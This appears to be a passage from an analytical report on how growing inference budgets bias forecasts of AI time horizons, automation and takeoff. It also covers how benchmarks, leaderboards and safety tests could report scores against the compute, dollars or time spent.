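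Let G(X) be the growth rate of X, and let γ be the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Then G(Y) = γ (G(C) + G(A)). Whitfill and colleagues assume that training compute and experiment compute both grow in step with their total, K, which gives

G(Y) = γ (1 + λ/β) G(K)

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Under this equation, γ must then have been constant too, which makes F a power law. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

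For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The forecast reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of the 2029 implied by the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the time before them falls in the period of slower growth. The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms ever faster without more compute, because research labour does not appear in the equation for A.

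The evidence for a constant γ comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each trained at several sizes with much the same algorithms. A single slope fitted log horizon against log training compute well across about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. Allowing for that curvature lengthened the forecast delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, and none of these models produces long reasoning before answering, so the test shows little about what happens when inference budgets change.

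### What changes when the horizon also depends on the budget

The compute series behind the forecast leaves out inference. If the horizon depends on the inference budget T as well, so that Y = F(AC, T), its growth rate becomes

G(Y) = γ (1 + λ/β) G(K) + e G(T)

where e is again the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% larger budget. If budgets did not grow between 2019 and 2025, the last term is zero and the original result stands. If they did grow, constant growth in Y and K no longer proves that γ was constant. A falling γ could have gone unnoticed because budgets grew faster or became more useful.

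The forecast also multiplies future compute growth by the past ratio G(Y)/G(K). That ratio now includes e G(T)/G(K), which is the omitted-variable bias from the first section expressed in growth rates. As a hypothetical example, suppose that larger budgets supplied a quarter of past horizon growth, that the horizon doubled every seven months, and that compute growth now halves. The new doubling time depends on what happens to budgets:

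| Growth in budgets | Horizon growth relative to the past | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the old rate | 62.5% | 11 months |
| Halves along with compute growth | 50% | 14 months |
| Stops | 37.5% | 19 months |

Only the middle row agrees with Whitfill and colleagues' model. There is some reason to expect the outcome in that row, because training and inference compete for the same chips. Epoch AI calculated that if α orders of magnitude of inference compute replace β orders of magnitude of training compute, a developer minimises total compute by using a share α/(α + β) of it for training. At the corrected GPQA exchange rate of 1.16, that is 54% for training and 46% for inference. A developer who followed this rule would slow the growth of both together, though total inference compute also depends on how many tasks customers submit.

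Proportional growth also survives if budgets rise only because tasks get longer. In that case T grows at the same rate as Y, and solving for G(Y) gives

G(Y) = γ (1 + λ/β) G(K) / (1 − e)

The constant is larger, but halving compute growth still halves horizon growth. The reanalysis of METR's runs supports this case, since the cost of successful runs relative to human pay showed no upward trend. The forecast is less reliable if developers also spent more per hour of human work replaced.

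In their appendices, Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95. They also cite estimates that researchers supply two thirds of the input to algorithmic research and that OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. By a rough calculation, these values explain about 70% of the horizon's growth if compute grew as fast as the horizon, as it roughly did for OpenAI. Larger inference budgets could explain the rest, but so could a γ of 0.64, and two model families are too few to rule out that value.

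The same framework puts algorithmic progress at a factor of about 3.5 a year. If rising inference budgets accounted for a quarter of the growth in time horizons, that estimate would fall to about 1.8. The assumption of constant growth is also less plausible than when the paper appeared, because METR's newer data show horizons doubling much faster from 2024 onwards.

### The AI Futures Model

Many forecasters want a date for a particular event instead of a horizon. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, a milestone the group calls Automated Coder. The model converts METR's trend in horizon over time into a trend over effective compute. It then extends that trend to the horizon its users think an Automated Coder needs, to find the effective compute required. A simulation of compute, staff and AI assistance gives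 the date when a company reaches that level.

In the comments under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), another copy of the post, one of the developers explains that the model uses time horizon for nothing else. Once known, the required effective compute anchors a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do.

The most contentious setting is the doubling difficulty growth factor, d, which makes each doubling of the horizon easier or harder than the last. If the next doubling takes u orders of magnitude of effective compute, n doublings take

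u (1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = u (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

for d other than 1, and nu when d is 1. Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 11 doublings. At d = 1 they require 11u, but at d = 0.9 only 6.9u. With d = 0.9 the sum can never exceed 10u, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of effective compute. The developers want this possibility because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length.

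The data hardly constrain d. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing d can move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. With the other parameters at Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, switching to a purely exponential trend delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034.

The forecasts also changed with new METR data. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In December, Kokotajlo had suspected that the faster trend since 2024 came from an expansion of reinforcement learning that was too rapid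 to sustain. That expansion also taught models to use larger inference budgets, so the faster doubling time may partly reflect two temporary effects, the expansion itself and the growth in usable budgets.

### How the AI Futures Model treats inference spending

The AI Futures Project's model limits inference compute at the Automated Coder milestone, but the METR horizons that determine the effective compute required to reach it have no equivalent limit. A footnote in the project's post sets the limit at 5% of the company's compute, so a system that could replace the coding staff only by using half the company's chips would not qualify. According to a reader's summary in the comments, the model also divides compute in fixed percentages between training, experiments and automated coders.

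If rising inference budgets accounted for a quarter of past horizon growth, each doubling at a constant budget takes a third more effective compute than the model assumes. The formula for n doublings is proportional to u, so the distance to the Automated Coder also grows by a third, whatever the value of d. If effective compute kept growing at the same rate but budgets stopped growing, a milestone three years away would become four years away.

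The developers have already corrected a similar omission. Their original calculation assumed that AI assistance had not yet affected progress. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project explained that this assumption would lead to an underestimate of the growth in effective compute behind recent horizon gains, making the forecast too early. Ignoring growth in inference budgets relative to the work done would have the same effect.

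The update also reduces the model's dependence on METR by adding two other ways to estimate the required effective compute. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift reflects the budgets engineers actually use, but its growth could still come partly from higher spending per engineer.

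The other method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The update acknowledges that this method ignores changes in the share of compute used for inference. Horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the model's developers found somewhat encouraging. But larger inference budgets could have raised all three, so the similar dates do not show that budgets had little effect. The developers also call it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines capability.

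### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Other models forecast the share of human work that AI can do. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, studies AI takeoff, defined as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

The Full Takeoff Model assumes that some amount of training compute, usually set at 10^36 FLOP, would have been enough for full automation even with 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms lower that requirement. Davidson's best guess is that AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 10,000 times less effective compute than AI that can do all of them, though he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. As the largest training run grows, AI can do more of the tasks in between.

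In a simple version of the model, investment by people raises effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. In the full model, AI automates research and raises investment, and the crossing takes about five years at Davidson's best-guess settings. The median across many combinations of settings is about three years.

Davidson's forecast accounts for inference because automating a task requires both a capable model and enough chips to run the copies that would replace people. Developers in his forecast can also use large amounts of runtime compute to reach full automation sooner. He cites this trade-off as one of three changes behind his median date of 2043, which is ten years earlier than the median in the model he extended.

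The exchange rates measured for language models show how the two roles of runtime compute conflict. If training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a developer who can do without one order of magnitude of it reaches a capability two years early. At an exchange rate of 1.16 orders of magnitude of inference compute per order of magnitude of training compute, each task then needs about 14 times the inference compute, so the same chips can replace only a fourteenth as many people. The GPQA bands give exchange rates of 0.8 to 2.3, which reduce the number of people the chips can replace by a factor of 6 to 200. The trade therefore brings forward the date when AI can do a task more than the date when it can do it everywhere.

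Epoch AI's GATE puts a similar process inside a model of the whole economy. Investment pays for compute to train and run AI systems, and those systems automate more tasks. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give full automation in 2034. Because GATE tracks compute for deployment, a rise in inference compute per task would limit how much work its AI systems could do. But a forecaster who estimates the training requirement from recent benchmark scores would still need to know the inference budgets used to get those scores.

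Davidson's 2023 estimate of software progress, a doubling about once a year, predates reasoning models, so their larger inference budgets cannot have inflated it. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move the model's median from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. If the newer estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from larger inference budgets, an updated model could count those gains twice, once as better software and again when the model lets developers substitute runtime compute for training compute.

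Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* explicitly counts inference-time techniques such as o1's as software progress. It assumes that software supplied half of recent AI progress and simulates further software progress with compute held constant. Techniques that make better use of the same number of tokens fit that simulation, but techniques that use more tokens on every task do not, because with a fixed number of chips the AIs doing the research would have to do fewer tasks.

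### Budgets and the number of AI workers

Suppose a developer's chips produce 10^15 tokens a day. They can complete 10^9 tasks a day if each takes a million tokens, but only 10^7 if each takes 100 million. If each task replaces one hour of human work, and a person works eight hours a day, the chips do the work of 125 million people in the first case and 1.25 million in the second.

The size of the tasks matters as much as the number of tokens. Let R be the tokens produced per day, T the tokens per task and t the human hours each task replaces. The equivalent number of workers is

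R t / (8T)

If each task that takes 100 million tokens replaces 100 hours of human work, the chips again do the work of 125 million people. The labour they supply falls only when replacing an hour of human work takes more tokens.

Ord argues that such a rise would reduce how much work a new model could do when it arrives. The chips that trained a model can run many copies of it on the first day, perhaps millions, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimates. If the model needs 100 times more inference per task than an equally capable model that relied on pre-training, it can take on only 1% as many tasks, or the developer could run the same number of copies 100 times more slowly. Amodei put current systems at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the slowed copies would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

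Each tenfold increase in inference can also make a task up to ten times as expensive. Ord concludes that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Policymakers could then see a demonstration of such a system, and safety researchers could study it, before it transformed the economy. High costs would also weaken a feedback loop in which developers use profits from cheap AI labour to buy more chips and run more copies.

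The main reply is that costs fall quickly once a capability exists. Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison implies a fivefold decline per year, which would eliminate a hundredfold cost disadvantage in just under three years. At the same rate, a system that needed half a company's compute to replace its coders would meet the AI Futures Model's 5% limit after about 17 months. The fivefold figure comes from one benchmark over eight months, and prices also reflect profit margins, so the compute needed per task may fall faster or slower.

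A three-year delay would hardly matter in a ten-year takeoff. In a one-year takeoff, however, a fivefold decline in inference cost would still leave the developer with only 5% of the workers that the cheaper model would have supplied, unless AI researchers sped up the decline. METR's run data suggest that frontier models do not start with such a large disadvantage on software tasks, since successful runs typically cost about 3% of human pay.

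### Two readings of the past trend

If better models produced most of the past gains, and inference budgets grew mainly because tasks did, then the fitted relationship between effective compute and capability carries over to future models. New systems would also be cheap enough to run in large numbers, and their copies could speed up the research that produced them. Both effects favour a fast takeoff. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions, though, progress would also be more vulnerable to a slowdown in compute, because no separate growth in budgets would offset the slowdown.

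If much of the gain instead came from spending more per hour of human work, a model that counts this spending as better software will overestimate what research effort achieves, and therefore how much automated researchers would speed up progress. In the AI Futures Model, the speed of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI improves at research taste, which is the ability to choose and interpret experiments. Its developers estimated this rate of improvement from how fast AI systems had moved through the human range on various measures. If larger budgets contributed to that speed, the estimate is too high for a future with constant budgets. Starting with fewer copies of the AI would slow takeoff further.

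Expensive early systems could still have a large effect if a company reserved them for its most valuable research. The number of AI workers could then rise steeply as costs fell. If a developer doubled its chips in a year while the compute needed per task fell fivefold, it could run ten times as many workers. Larger inference budgets would also let a developer reach a capability sooner than training alone, so on this reading takeoff could start earlier as well as have a slower first phase.

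## Proposals for fixing or reporting inference budgets

Forecasters could correct for larger inference budgets more easily if developers published those budgets with their scores. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that omitting them also hides how much a new model has improved. His example was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI introduced with a table giving one score per model on each test. On some tests it was only a few percentage points ahead of GPT-5.4, and for a few hours people doubted that it was much better. Brown explains in *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), an interview on the No Priors podcast, that GPT-5.4 uses far more thinking time at its maximum setting and that GPT-5.5 has a substantial lead when thinking time is equal.

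More thinking time seldom lowers a score, so GPT-5.4 would probably not have scored higher if limited to GPT-5.5's shorter time. The gap between the two models at that budget would therefore be at least as large as the gap in the grid. When the newer model thinks for longer, as o1 did compared with GPT-4o, a grid can overstate the improvement.

### Brown's recommendations

Brown asks developers and benchmark makers either to set an inference budget in tokens, money or time, or to plot the score against the compute used. He says that letting every model think until its score stopped rising worked for models like GPT-3, which could not think productively for long, but GPT-5.5 with a good scaffold can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks. Either proposal would expose an easy way to inflate results, in which a developer runs a model five times, has a judge pick the best answer and presents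 the higher score as progress. Brown would also hold routers, which divide work among several models, to the same budgets as single models.

Most safety frameworks, the policies under which AI companies test for dangerous capabilities before a release, don't say how much testers should spend. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) puts the usual budget below $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. He wants companies to test up to a budget they can afford and project the results to larger ones. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he also proposes updating the frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. Capping what users can spend per query would not make this update unnecessary, because a user can combine many cheap queries into one expensive attempt, as the speakers point out in *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*,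 an interview published by The Transcript Desk.

Brown's other reason for running expensive tests is that they show what will soon be cheap. He suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. If costs fell fivefold a year, as Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison implies, that ten-thousandfold drop would take nearly six years. Expensive tests may therefore give much more warning than his example suggests.

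### Six ways to turn a curve into a number

A published curve contains more information than a single score, but leaderboards and regulators often need one number. METR's 2026 review of capability metrics gives formulas for the main ways to reduce a curve to one. In the table, s_A(x) is an agent's score when it spends x, s_H(x) is a human's score for the same spending, and an asterisk marks a value the tester chooses.

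| Metric | Formula | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | s_A(x*) | Scores change little beyond x* | Always defined, but depends on x* if scores keep rising |
| Score at a practical plateau | s_A(x) where the slope falls below a chosen minimum | The curve flattens at an affordable budget | Undefined if the slope never falls that far |
| Expenditure at fixed score | The smallest x with s_A(x) ≥ s* | Better models need less by a constant factor | No finite value if the model never reaches s* |
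| Returns to expenditure | The slope of s_A, or of log s_A, against log x | The curve is straight on those axes | No single value if the slope changes |
| Expenditure-adjusted score | The ŝ for which U(ŝ, 0) = max U(s_A(x), x) | A known trade-off U between score and cost | Undefined until someone chooses U |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest x with s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) | Agents lead at low spending and humans at high | No finite value if the agent always leads |

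A low fixed budget can keep a benchmark useful when the best models would otherwise solve nearly all of it, an advantage the table leaves out. METR notes this about AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens. Tests that allow no visible thinking are the extreme case of a low budget.

A hypothetical pair of models illustrates how far the first three metrics can disagree. At 10,000 tokens, model A scores 50% and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, while model B scores 40% and gains 10 points.

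| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 10,000 tokens | 50% | 40% |
| Score at 1 million tokens | 60% | 60% |
| Score at 100 million tokens | 70% | 80% |
| Tokens needed for 55% | 100,000 | about 316,000 |
| Tokens needed for 70% | 100 million | 10 million |
| Score at a plateau | None in this range | None in this range |

Depending on the inference budget a tester fixes, model A or model B can score higher, or the two can tie. Fixing a target score instead has the same problem, because B needs three times as many tokens as A to reach 55% but only a tenth as many to reach 70%.

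In the plateau row, the tester looks for a flat stretch on a logarithmic axis. A tester could instead stop when the gain per additional token falls below some minimum. With a minimum of one point per million tokens, testing stops at about 2.2 million tokens for A, which scores 61.7%, and at 4.3 million for B, which scores 66.4%. With a minimum of one point per 100,000 tokens, testing stops at a tenth of those budgets, and A narrowly leads, 56.7% to 56.4%.

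The expenditure-adjusted score makes explicit how much a point is worth, a judgement that such a minimum leaves implicit. Suppose a user values a point as much as a million tokens, so U is the score minus one point per million tokens used. The best budgets are then the same 2.2 and 4.3 million tokens, and the adjusted scores are 59.5 for A and 62.0 for B. For a user who values a point at only 100,000 tokens, the adjusted scores at their best budgets are 54.5 for A and 52.0 for B. This metric gives each user a clear answer, but a leaderboard that used it would have to apply one trade-off to everybody.

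Reporting the slope as well as a score would show why A and B switch order. If a curve is log-linear, one score and the slope determine the rest of it. Real curves bend, so a tester would also need to state the range of budgets over which the slope holds.

### Where agents and humans cross

The expenditure horizon compares the whole agent curve with the human one. Researchers at METR introduced it in July 2026 and applied it to NanoGPT, a small language model that agents try to train more efficiently. They define it as the amount of money at which an agent and a human, each spending that amount, improve the result equally. METR expects agents to do better than people below the horizon and worse above it, so above it the whole budget would be better given to a person.

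METR warns that the spending level at which the two curves cross is unstable when their slopes are similar. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent scores 30% for $10 and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in spending, while humans score 24% for the same amount and gain 12 points. The curves cross at $10,000. If humans actually gain 11 points, the crossing moves to $10 million. A one-point error in the human slope, which a tester might have estimated from a few paid experts, changes the result by a factor of 1,000.

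The horizon also has no finite value once an agent beats people at every budget. METR suggests that the ratio of human to agent cost at a fixed score remains useful in that case. This ratio is the inverse of the cost ratio in the reanalysis of METR's software tasks, and it can keep rising after the human and agent curves no longer cross. But it again requires choosing a target score.

### Tokens, dollars and time

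All six metrics need a unit for x. Tokens are convenient for comparing runs of one model because they don't depend on prices or on how busy the provider's servers are. But they are a poor guide to cost when comparing different models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists OpenAI's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. The same token budget therefore costs four times as much for Astra as for Sol.

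Dollars are closer to what a user or an attacker cares about, but a price change can shift the curve without any change in the model. OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and cut the price of cached input, the text a model has already processed, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. An agent run that uses 9.5 million tokens of cached input, 300,000 of new input and 200,000 of output would cost $22.50 at the old prices and $14.20 at the new ones. A chart of score against dollars would show the newer model reaching the same score for 37% less money, even if it did exactly the same work.

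Time matters most to someone waiting for an answer. Brown's slides describe o1 working for seconds, o3 for minutes, the model that won gold at the mathematics olympiad for hours, and current scaffolds for days or weeks. A time limit favours systems that run many agents in parallel, an approach Brown calls faster but less efficient in compute. It also favours the provider with the fastest hardware.

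Whatever unit testers use, they have to decide what to count. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes two uses of compute that are easy to miss: inference hidden in the evaluation software, and work that some systems do before a question arrives, which lets them answer it with several times less compute. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting tests, asks evaluators to explain what their figures for tokens, dollars and time include, and how the resources they used differ from what they planned to use.

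Separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens would be the most useful record. Readers could convert them into dollars at any later price, but couldn't recover the counts from a dollar total. Elapsed time would still have to be reported separately.

### Telling a model its budget

A tester can get a curve of score against inference budget from one long run by checking the score at successive points, as METR and AISI have done. This curve misses any gain from the agent planning for a smaller budget. In its review, METR recommends telling both humans and agents their budget and how they will be scored, but says the size of the effect is unclear.

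Separate runs at each inference budget would measure how performance depends on the budget, and the smaller runs can add little to the total compute. If the budgets are 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens, the four runs use at most 11.11 million tokens, about 11% more than the largest budget alone. If each budget is double the previous one, the total is at most about twice the largest budget.

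Separate runs also produce a finished submission at each budget. In a single long run, the tester may have to grade half-finished work, which METR found difficult when checking takes a lot of resources. The NanoGPT researchers had to revalidate intermediate results after the runs. However, a stated budget tests the model's planning as well as its ability to do the task, and agents sometimes stop with most of their budget unused.

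Some testers already state the limit. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis tells agents in one of its workplace tests that they have up to 500 steps. But steps limit compute only loosely, since a model can reason briefly or at length before each one.

### What leaderboards show

ARC Prize's reporting comes close to what Brown recommends, and in the interview he praises the organization for moving early to charts with cost on the horizontal axis. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and connects the points for one model at different effort settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal.

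ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can continue from earlier work.

| Effort setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
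|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

Higher effort settings mostly cost less, probably because a model that thinks more before each move solves a game in fewer moves, while one that hasn't understood the rules keeps adding to the cost with moves that make no progress. A line connecting effort settings on a cost chart therefore isn't always a capability curve, since the tester chose the effort but the cost depended on how well the model played. To find what GPT-6 Astra can do for $10,000, a tester would have to cap spending at that amount.

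The choice of harness affected scores more than the effort setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat the same model at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also criticizes a widely shared comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because only the first score came from the adapter. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already reported in July 2026 that retaining reasoning and compressing the conversation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With compression, the model also wrote fewer output tokens.

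ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without giving the harness, effort setting or cost. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a special setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the gap of almost 30 points is not the effect of a larger budget. The adapter was cheaper at every effort setting, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved. Those combinations leave out games that only one harness solved, so the saving on the full set could be larger or smaller. However, the adapter gives the model more of its earlier thinking to work from at each move, which a tester could count as a larger budget if they measure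 the information a model can use rather than the tokens it writes. Without the costs of the two GPT-6.2 Astra runs, nobody can tell whether the pattern held for that model.

The harness can change which model leads. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. On ARC Prize's results page, Fable scores 97.72% but is behind Astra. A reader therefore needs to know the whole procedure as well as the budget. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the procedure includes how the system divides its budget, searches, decides when to stop and combines answers, along with any calls to a verifier or judge.

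Artificial Analysis ranks models at their top effort settings. It aims to test all models under identical conditions, but token limits vary because it gives each reasoning model the maximum output its developer allows. Non-reasoning models get at most 16,384 output tokens. Artificial Analysis also charts each model's score against its cost and its output tokens per task, and marks the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on both score and resource use.

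These charts show progress differently from the ranking. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in the ranking, scoring 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol only matched GPT-6 Astra's score, but at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of that saving came from cheaper tokens, which cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, so a chart of tokens alone would have shown a much smaller improvement.

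The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton University, also shows the cost of agents alongside their accuracy. METR quotes some of the same researchers, who argue that a contest judged on accuracy alone rewards whoever retries most. They give the example of AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022 that solved almost no problems on its first try, but over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

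### What developers report

Developers increasingly mention efficiency when they release a model, but a curve of performance against inference budget would be more useful. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If both claims hold on the same test, the improvement can't have come from longer outputs. Readers still can't tell how the old and new models would compare at a budget that neither used.

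Another simple option is to compare the costs of nearly equal scores. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 per task, about a seventh of the $13.62 per task for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6%. Such pairs occur only by chance when developers publish one or two points per model.

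A single inference setting is hardest to defend in safety testing. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that it generally treats the model's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more parallel compute, and tests Pro separately in certain cases. Relying on these proxies is reasonable for behaviour that changes little with compute, such as whether the model refuses a harmful request, but riskier for dangerous capabilities, which may grow with the budget. The Pro setting's budget is also far below the $10 million that Brown has in mind.

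### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether a model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve with some consistency, has stopped rising with more compute. A failure below that budget may mean only that the model ran out of tokens, so a low score is better evidence of low capability when the budget is above the minimum. AISI also plans to report reliability against budget, because a larger budget can help a model solve the same tasks more often even after its reach has levelled off.

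The proposal is a version of METR's plateau rule that tracks which tasks a model can solve instead of its average score. It has the same weakness, because the set of solvable tasks can stop growing for a while before a larger budget adds the next one. No model completed AISI's longest simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so tests that stopped at 10 million would have shown no completions and no sign that a larger budget would produce any. AISI also cites a recent model that used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding existing programs, and made progress that earlier models could not.

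The minimum budget needed to measure a model's full reach also differs between models. Suppose an older model's reach stops rising at 1 million tokens and a newer one's at 30 million. Testing both at 1 million would hide part of the newer model's ability, while 30 million is fair to both because the older model can use the extra tokens or stop early. Testers can therefore use the largest minimum as a shared budget, though it may rise with each release and require them to rerun older models.

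McFadyen and colleagues recommend that anyone tracking a trend test every model with the same procedure over the same wide range of budgets, or account explicitly for the differences. They also want testers to report whether a score is close to its limit or only a lower bound because the budget ran out. Epoch AI's index instead keeps each model's best score at any setting, which suits a record of the best results so far better than a measurement of growth at equal spending.

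Benchmark makers can help by choosing tasks of varied difficulty. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that extra compute changes little if the tasks are all easy or all so hard that a model rarely succeeds.

### The expense of large budgets

The main objection to these proposals is their cost. GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $360,000 in total. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* warned, when o1-pro cost $600 per million output tokens, that rising costs would leave fewer laboratories able to confirm or challenge a developer's results. If only developers can afford full curves, independent testers will have to trust the developers' results.

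Costs vary widely between tests. AISI's cyber runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five runs on each of its 71 exercises would cost roughly $3,600. Many tests could include a large budget at that price. Time is harder to save, since a month-long run delays the result by a month whatever it costs, and developers sometimes release new models within weeks of each other.

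Brown suggests that testers measure the slope of the curve relating score to inference budget and extrapolate beyond the largest budget they can afford. He points to AISI's curves, which rise fairly steadily up to 100 million tokens, but says there has been little research on how to do this. AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs and lists the question as open.

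Projecting from a $100 test to a $10 million attack spans five orders of magnitude, so a slope error of 2 points per tenfold increase in spending becomes an error of 10 points in the projected score. The slope may also change over that range, as it does when a model draws repeated samples on a hard task.

Testers can check an extrapolation method on curves they already have by fitting the points below 1 million tokens and comparing the projected score at 50 million with the actual one. But a method that passes on older models may fail on newer ones, because newer models often gain more from a large budget. In safety tests, these failures would matter most where a model scores zero in every low-budget run, because extrapolating from those zeros gives another zero whether the model lacks the ability or needs ten times the tokens.

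Some long runs are still necessary, but not on every task. AISI reserves very large budgets for its hardest tasks. If a model solves 90 of 100 tasks within 1 million tokens each, testing only the other ten at 100 million uses at most 1 billion additional tokens, while testing all 100 at that budget could use up to 10 billion. The difference is smaller when runs end at the first correct answer, because solved tasks then use only a small part of the larger budget. Testers would also have to repeat some of the easier tasks to measure reliability, but they could do that at the smaller budget.
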